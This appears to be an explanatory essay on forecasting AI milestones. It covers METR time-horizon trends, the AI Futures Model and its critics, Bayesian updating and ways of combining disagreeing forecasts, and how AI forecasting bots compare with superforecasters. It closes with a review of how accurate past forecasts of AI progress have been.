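Someone who cares about the 8-hour horizon probably sees it as a proxy for 8 hours of real work. METR points out that its tasks, some of which come from RE-Bench, are tidier than real work. The people it times are also new to the task, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project might be much faster. Readers tend to ignore these qualifications. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* recounts that posts on X often share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

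The gap seems to be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's. METR's November results also suggest a large gap. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

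If the gap is constant, it delays the milestone by a little under two years, because a factor of 33 to 41 is just over five doublings at 131 days each. But Naam also finds that the gap has been growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If so, a forecaster should extrapolate the slower internal trend instead of adding two years. Few people outside the companies have enough data to do that yet.

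Errors in the human task times matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with those times treated as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would shift a forecast date by about five months if horizons double every 131 days. The doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimated horizons.

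### The AI Futures Model

Extending a trend does not explain why it might speed up. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is meant to represent the main reason, which is that AI can help build better AI. Its central milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

The model tracks effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the programming. This speeds up research, which improves the algorithms and raises effective compute further. A forecaster enters a range of values for each input, and the model runs many simulations using different values from those ranges. If the Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2028 in 40% of the simulations, the model's probability of arrival by then is 40%.

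At first the AI Futures Project used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The new model's forecast was three to five years later than the previous model's, largely because it assumed a smaller speed-up from partly automated research. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasts moved earlier again, with Daniel Kokotajlo's median going from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one.

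Going from 1.5 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 10.4 doublings. At a steady four months each, starting in April 2026, they would take until about October 2029. Kokotajlo's median was more than a year earlier, presumably because each doubling in the model can take less time than the one before.

The best-known criticism concerns that assumption. One of the model's 33 parameters sets how quickly the doublings shorten. Thomas Kwa showed in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing this parameter alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He doubts that anyone can estimate it from time horizons, which he considers too poorly defined. If he is right, much of the model's forecast comes from its developers' intuition about one parameter.

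In August 2026 the project largely accepted this point and gave most weight to a different input, coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, so an uplift of 1 means no help at all. The project published a simple version with only three inputs, in which uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

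log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months

which gives about May 2028. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months, so this method depends much less on a guess about the finish line.

The date depends heavily on the starting uplift, though. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR believed its figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true uplift in August was 1.04, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030.

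Experiments may narrow this range. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a piece of training code run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Repeating the test over several generations of models could show how fast uplift grows. This experiment doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI, and a single task is a narrow basis for a forecast about a whole company.

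Kwa also built his own 8-parameter model, which leaves out time horizons and assumes that AI never reaches full automation. If AI has automated a fraction f of the work and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is 2 times as fast at 50%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. His median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032, and he concludes that the larger model's results still hold after considerable simplification.

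This is only a partial defence. Kwa took many of his input ranges from other timelines models and from asking around, and he says the work took about 15 hours. The two models therefore share some guesses, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between separate lines of research. There is also little past data to test either model against, because AI did little AI research before 2025.

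The project's dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development. A planner who gives an Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by some date under that condition, but sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, should plan on 0.8 × 60%, or 48%.

### Updating on one new result

However a forecaster reached her number, she will have to revise it when a new model comes out. Bayes' rule tells her by how much. In its most convenient form, for two competing hypotheses,

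new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under A / probability of the evidence under B)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally likely under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and should not change the probability, however impressive it looks.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast that soon needed updating. In January she predicted the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. A few weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of a little over five hours. By March, Cotra thought her forecasts for software engineering were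 much too conservative.

To work out the size of such an update, suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to a slow trend, in which the time horizon doubles every 196 days, and a fast one, in which it doubles every 89 days. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, the slow trend predicts about 7.0 hours for the new model and the fast trend about 9.6. The measured result of 12 hours is above both predictions but closer to the fast trend's. The measurement was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and models also scatter around any trend. If a typical error is a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, a result of 12 hours is 1.7 times as likely under the fast trend. Her odds for the fast trend therefore rise from 1:1 to 1.7:1, which raises her probability from 50% to 63%.

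If the test's typical error had been only a factor of 1.2, the same 12-hour result would have been about 40 times as likely under the fast trend as under the slow one, and her probability of the fast trend would have risen to 98%. So when the test is noisy, a model that more than doubles the record can justify only a modest change in that probability. Her probability of reaching a milestone changes even less. If she gives the milestone a 95% chance by her deadline under the fast trend and 40% under the slow one, the noisy result raises her overall probability from 68% to 75%.

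Disappointing results are evidence too. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster. A forecaster who had given very fast progress a 20% chance, and who thought a result this modest was 20% likely if progress was very fast and 90% likely if it wasn't, would have lowered the chance of very fast progress to about 5%.

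Bayes' rule is harder to apply to evidence that was very unlikely under a forecaster's whole model. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model.

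They kept only the simulated runs that matched the new figure. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This milestone is reached when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Also requiring the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May made the date later, because it meant progress was growing less steeply. Simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All of the forecasters ended up expecting the milestone in 2027. Previously, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

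Filtering the runs is a correct use of Bayes' rule if the model is sound and the figure of 1.7 is right. But a result with a probability below 4% under the model is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster had been 80% confident in the model and thought such a speed-up had a 20% probability if the model was wrong. Her confidence in the model should fall to 0.8 × 0.04 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 44%. She would then have reason to give more than half the weight to forecasts made some other way. This calculation doesn't allow for the possibility that METR's estimate was too high, and METR said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in their model and reached no strong conclusions.

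## Combining forecasts that disagree

Forecasters who have seen the same results and updated on them carefully can still give very different probabilities. Suppose a company will tighten its security if the probability of a dangerous milestone within a year is at least 10%, a threshold it set by weighing the harm from a miss against the harm from a false alarm. It asks five forecasters, who answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. There are three common ways to combine these into one probability.

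| Method | Calculation | Result | At least 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Take the middle answer | 5% | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the five odds, take the fifth root, convert back | 7.7% | No |
| Arithmetic mean | Add the five answers and divide by five | 17.6% | Yes |

The geometric mean here uses odds, p/(1 − p), so a probability of 1% becomes 0.0101 and 60% becomes 1.5. The fifth root of the product of the five odds is 0.0835, which converts back to a probability of 0.0835/1.0835, or 7.7%. Averaging the five log-odds and converting the result to a probability gives the same answer.

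The company's decision therefore depends on how it combines the forecasts. The company should choose a method before seeing the results, because anyone who chooses afterward can pick the one that gives the decision they want.

### When each method makes sense

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the five forecasters has the right picture of the world and the company has no idea which, because each then has a one-in-five chance of being right. Disagreements about AI milestones are often of this kind. Forecasters at 60% and 1% probably disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development, and the truth needn't lie in between. The drawback is that one extreme forecast can decide the result. The 60% forecast adds 12 percentage points to the mean by itself, so the mean would be above 10% even if the other four forecasters had said zero.

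The geometric mean makes more sense when everyone is judging similar evidence with some random error. It also gives the same result whether the company combines the forecasts before or after updating them by Bayes' rule. If a new test result is twice as likely when the milestone is near as when it isn't, all five forecasters should double their odds, and the geometric mean rises to 14.3% either way. The arithmetic mean comes to 24.8% if the forecasters update first and 29.9% if the company averages first. But the geometric mean is sensitive to answers near zero. If the lowest forecaster had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the geometric mean would have dropped from 7.7% to 3.2%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly have moved.

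The median protects against careless and dishonest answers. If a forecaster who wants the company to act raises her answer from 60% to 99%, the median stays at 5%. For yes/no questions, Metaculus's public Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

When a question has several possible outcomes, the median probabilities may not add up to 100%. If three people give three scenarios 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for each scenario is 30%, and the total is only 90%. Metaculus rescales the medians so that they total 100%. LEAP, the expert panel, normally reports medians but used averages for its question about slow, moderate and rapid progress.

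For a decision about safeguards, the arithmetic mean seems the best starting point, as long as the forecasters with extreme answers can give reasons for them. The expected harm from a miss is proportional to the probability, so a company that takes all five forecasters equally seriously shouldn't discard the 60% forecast.

### Extremizing

Averaging forecasts can also give a result that is too cautious. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. Two experts each see one flip land heads, so each gives a probability of 2/3 that the next flip will be heads. If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips, they have seen two heads between them, and the combined forecast should be 3/4, which is higher than any average of their forecasts.

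Forecasters therefore sometimes extremize, or push the average further from its starting point, usually by multiplying the average log-odds by a number greater than 1. In the coin example that number is about 1.58, which turns odds of 2 to 1 into 3 to 1. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proves that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never optimal, because it does not behave as if it pooled what the forecasters know. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) shows that how far to extremize depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

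This can go badly wrong with unlikely milestones. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 lowers the company's geometric mean from 7.7% to 2.4% and its arithmetic mean from 17.6% to 9.0%, so now none of the three methods reaches 10%. But that calculation pushes the forecasts away from 50%, which was the right starting point only for the coin. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) recommends including the probability that people would have given before seeing any private evidence. If that was 2%, a geometric mean of 7.7% means the evidence pointed upwards on balance, and extremizing should raise the number:

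−3.89 + 1.5 × (−2.48 + 3.89) = −1.78

Log-odds of −3.89 correspond to a probability of 2%, −2.48 to 7.7% and −1.78 to about 14%. The same five answers and the same multiplier have produced both 2.4% and 14%.

If all five had started at 2% and seen completely separate evidence, the correct combined probability would be 96%. That would be far too high for five people who have mostly read the same METR results. The more information forecasters share, the less extremizing *Bayesian Ensembles* recommends, and the more often it recommends pulling the average towards the middle instead. People who build forecasting bots for Metaculus's tournaments disagree about whether extremizing helps. For AI milestones, it is probably safer not to extremize.

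### Shared mistakes

Averaging removes errors only if they differ from person to person. If n forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two is r, the variance of their average error, as a share of one forecaster's, is

r + (1 − r)/n

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five forecasts reduces the error variance to 60% of a single forecast's, and averaging a thousand reduces it to about 50%. Averaging just two forecasts with independent errors would also reduce it to 50%.

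Recruiting from more professions may not help much. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. Adding AI forecasters doesn't help either if they make the same mistake as the human ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and that AI solved one within months.

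### What the median hides

LEAP panelists usually forecast a quantity by giving their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates. Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's estimates and combined the distributions, which let them split the total variation into the uncertainty within each person's forecast and the disagreement between people. Across all such questions in the first three waves, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between experts for 51%.

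For example, an even split occurs when one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours and another expects 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average variance within their forecasts is 25. Their central estimates are each 5 points from the shared average of 15%, so the variance between them is also 25. The total variance is 50, which gives a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Someone who consulted only one of the experts would see a range that is too narrow by a factor of 1.4.

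On the real version of this question, the median expert forecast for 2030 was 18% of US work hours. The typical expert's own middle range was 9% to 28%, and the combined distribution's was about 7% to 35%. Members of the public disagreed more than experts did, relative to their individual uncertainty, which accounted for only 37% of the variation in their forecasts.

A decision-maker who sees only the median can't tell whether the forecasters agree. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but a quarter gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Our company misses even more information if it hears only "5%", because it never learns that somebody said 60%. She may have made a mistake, or she may know about a test result the others haven't seen. Asking her why would probably be more useful than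 recruiting fifty more forecasters.

### Weighting by track record

The company could also give more weight to whoever has been right before. Counting the forecaster who said 60% twice would raise the geometric mean from 7.7% to 11.9%, which crosses the threshold, while counting the one who said 1% twice would lower it to 5.5%.

Track records are rarely good enough to justify such precise weights. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus scored AI forecasting bots on 297 questions and still couldn't clearly separate the ten best from one another. Records on elections and wars may also be a poor guide to skill at predicting AI progress, which top forecasters have repeatedly underestimated.

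Track records are more useful for deciding which forecasters to include. Metaculus chose teams of bots by their scores on one set of questions and tested the teams on another. Teams of two to ten beat the best single bot, but larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined.

### Markets and platforms

A prediction market combines forecasts through trading. People who think the price is wrong can buy or sell, confident traders can bet more, and those who are often wrong run out of money. The price is therefore a kind of weighted average, and nobody has to choose the weights.

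A market price or crowd forecast is hard to beat. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 sets of forecasts on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, could see the market price or crowd forecast from ten days earlier. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 sets did significantly worse than that figure and none did significantly better. However, half of the prices were within five points of 0% or 100%, so many questions were already close to settled.

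Markets have more trouble with distant milestones. At 5% interest, $100 paid in 14 years is worth only about $50 today. Unless the market pays interest on the money, a trader who gives the milestone a 20% chance should pay about $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is reached. A reader who takes that price as a probability will think the chance is 10%. Alexander says in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that some traders also exploit gaps between a question's resolution criteria and its ordinary meaning.

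### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasters are usually general-purpose language models inside software that guides their research. Cassi AI's system, one of the strongest, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final number.

Metaculus runs the most direct comparison with people. It gives about a hundred questions to ten Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their records, and to bots that can't see the Pros' answers. It then compares the combined forecast of the Pros with that of the ten best bots. The score is

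100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / Pros' probability for it)

so a negative score means the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the history.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
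| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By summer 2026, the difference was 0.3% and far from statistically significant. Four of the ten Pros were still ahead of every bot, down from nine in the spring.

The other main test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its yes/no questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. When *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced the test, expert forecasters clearly beat the best model. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

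*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. Always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, so even the best forecasters are closer to guessing than to perfect foresight. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't.

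### The dispute over ForecastBench

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the human scores come from a single session in July 2024, while AI systems keep improving and answer different questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters also had little chance to update their forecasts and worked largely alone, although Good Judgment's research found that teams do better than individuals.

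Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* cites the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Copying probably explains much of ordinary models' performance. Dominus found that the benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. But Cassi's system scored 76.6, so it must have done more than copy the price. Superforecasters, who could also see the price, scored 75.6.

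The Metaculus results counter the complaint about the human scores. People and bots face the same questions in the same season, and the Pros have three days and can read one another's forecasts and comments, yet the two groups score about the same. Good Judgment has a stronger case when it objects that these tests give little evidence about performance on the questions its clients ask, where data is thin and conditions are changing. Both tests have so far mostly scored questions that were settled within months. When LEAP asked superforecasters when AI would beat their 2024 score, the median answer was 2028, but many shared these doubts and thought the event would mean little, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

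A decision about an AI milestone may depend on conditional forecasts (how likely an event is with and without a given measure), which these tests leave out. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025. The experts he spoke to a year later still thought AI systems were behind top superforecasters.

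AI forecasts are cheap enough to collect in large numbers. Alexander paid $8 and waited five minutes for one system's estimate, which gave a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement between the two systems may be weaker evidence than it looks, because many forecasting bots use the same underlying models. When Metaculus surveyed bot makers in spring 2026, nine of the ten highest-ranked respondents from outside Metaculus were using GPT-5.4.

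If our company adds five AI forecasts of 2% to its five human ones, the arithmetic mean drops from 17.6% to 9.8%, just below the company's threshold. If all five AI forecasts come from the same model and the company counts them as one forecast, the mean is 15% and the company acts.

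## How accurate forecasts of AI milestones have been

A company that will act if a milestone's probability reaches 10%, and receives a forecast of 5%, is relying on events given a 5% chance to happen about one time in twenty. People have been forecasting AI milestones long enough to allow a rough check of their accuracy. Most expected slower progress than occurred, though not on every question, and some well-known forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

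### Benchmark scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted AI scores on two benchmarks, MATH (problems from mathematics competitions) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). Progress was much faster than they predicted. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasts were again too low in a follow-up contest for 2023.

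In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

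| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these four results between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four depended largely on how fast language models improved over the same three years. Counted as one question with an average ratio, they favour the experts by less than 3 to 1. If they were independent, Bayes' rule would multiply the four ratios, and they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

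The experts' lead may also be partly due to optimism about their own fields. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field. Such optimism makes forecasts more accurate when the field moves fast but less accurate otherwise. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

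Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suited those rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median didn't beat extending the current trend.

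The AI Digest survey came closer. From November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, it collected forecasts of the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. They could also give an 80% interval, a range they were 80% sure would contain the result. The table uses the figures Epoch AI published.

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
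|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
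| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73.0% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, somewhat high on SWE-bench Verified, and 20 points low on Cybench. Among respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts, some hadn't extended the existing trend, and others expected company secrecy to keep published scores down, which it didn't. About 77% of the 906 usable intervals across the seven questions contained the result, close to the 80% expected from perfect calibration.

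OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 25%. Before the announcement, the median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was around 10% above.

LEAP's panelists have been less accurate on benchmarks. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, they forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast. However, a comment on the institute's post points out that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, about three more than a score of 14% would have required.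 Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would make the error larger.

The panel's time-horizon forecasts became outdated just as quickly. In May 2026, three days before the survey closed, Claude Mythos Preview's result exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours for the end of the year and came close to the experts' median. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most panelists did, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

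### Dangerous abilities and real-world effects

Benchmark scores are relatively easy to forecast because forecasters can extrapolate from past scores. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also forecast OpenAI's own risk ratings, which bear more directly on safeguards. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from Low to Medium and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would do the same. Both ratings rose as described. The median was only 30% for a rise from Medium to High on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, but that rise also happened.

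Someone who gave those three answers would have an average Brier score of 0.26, marginally worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three ratings from one company are a very small sample, but the largest error was on the most dangerous ability. Many respondents argued that a model would struggle to devise a truly new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they were wrong to doubt that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training, which was the other route to a High rating.

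Specialists also underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biosecurity study, forecasters expected AI to reach a virology milestone around 2030, but models had already passed it by the time the study came out. Epoch AI mentions another study from that year in which both superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much models could help. A government that used such a date to plan its laboratory security rules would have started planning after models had already passed the milestone.

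Revenue forecasts were also too low. The AI Digest forecasts were low partly because their starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the combined figure was about $6.4 billion by December. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even from the correct base it grew by a factor of about 4.8. In 2026, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

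Effects outside the AI companies have been slower to appear. The AI Digest respondents expected about three times as much public concern as polls found. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026, and he judges that they were right. However, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, while most panelists had expected 4%.

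### Mathematics

The most dramatic miss comes from a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed the field since 2016. The respondents had published at leading AI venues, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers up to that time. In Todd's paraphrase, the median respondent thought AI would not solve "an unsolved maths problem, like a Millennium problem" until about 2054.

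In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, on November 20, 2026.

Whether this meets the survey's milestone depends on what it means for AI to solve a problem. Alpöge and Claude worked together, so a strict judge could say that a mathematician solved it with a very good assistant. People had the same argument in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to another Millennium Prize problem. Awan (2026) notes in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that OpenAI's agents needed only 88 hours, but that human research preceded their work.

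LEAP's question is easier to resolve. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem, and the Riemann proof clearly qualifies. Even on a strict reading, the researchers' forecast of 2054 is probably too late, because AI that can do most of the work on the Riemann hypothesis today is unlikely to need until the 2050s to solve a comparable problem alone. If a Millennium problem was only an example, one of the other famous problems that AI solved in 2026 would also count.

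The researchers' forecast was less wrong than a 28-year error suggests. If they thought the milestone equally likely to arrive in any year, their median of 2054 implies a chance of about 4% by November 2026. On the same assumption, the LEAP experts' 60% by 2040 implies about 7%. Both implied chances would be lower if the forecasters expected the chance to grow with time, as many probably did. Todd gave 7% by December 2027 and now calls this "woefully off".

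One proof can't show that anyone was badly calibrated, but it is evidence in favor of forecasters who gave it a higher probability. If one forecaster had said 50% and another 5%, we should now trust the first ten times as much, relative to the second, as we did before the proof. Few people had been that confident. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted this kind of progress in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

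### Forecasts that came too early

Todd compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The main exception was leaders of AI companies, who slightly overestimated it. Reading their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have worked well.

Murphy and colleagues noted in 2025 that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI laboratories were warning of. Those leaders had a commercial reason to promise a lot, but they had also seen unreleased models, which is a reason not to dismiss their forecasts as salesmanship.

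*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) reports a worse record. By September 2026, only one of the five forecasts it had settled had come true, the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code. Five forecasts is a very small sample, and the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. It also grades by deadline, so a forecaster whose predictions all came true six months late would fail every time, while one whose predictions came true ten years early would pass, even though the first would be a better guide.

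The annual State of AI Report also grades its own predictions. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, each for the following year, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, mostly because of timing. The 2018 report, for example, predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. This was marked as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The predictions come without probabilities, so it is impossible to judge whether 33 hits out of 69 is a good result, though it would be perfect calibration if each prediction had been given a 48% chance.

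The best-documented forecast of fast progress is AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75%. Progress that takes a year in the scenario would take about 18 months at 65% of its pace, or 16 months at 75%.

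Even this scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It projected $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario also described the course of events its writers thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast, so some events should be expected to happen later than it described.

### How few separate tests there are

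Nearly all these studies agree on the direction of the error, and it's tempting to count each question as another confirmation. But a good year for language models raises scores in mathematics, programming and hacking together. Suppose someone scores a panel on 20 AI questions, and the errors on any two have a correlation of 0.5. The formula for averaging forecasters' errors works for questions too:

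r + (1 − r)/n = 0.5 + 0.5/20 = 0.525

Two independent questions would give 0.5, so the 20 questions provide about as much information about the panel's general bias as two independent ones would. The 906 AI Digest intervals have the same weakness. Everyone who answered a given question was forecasting the same number, so the 77% is based on only seven results.

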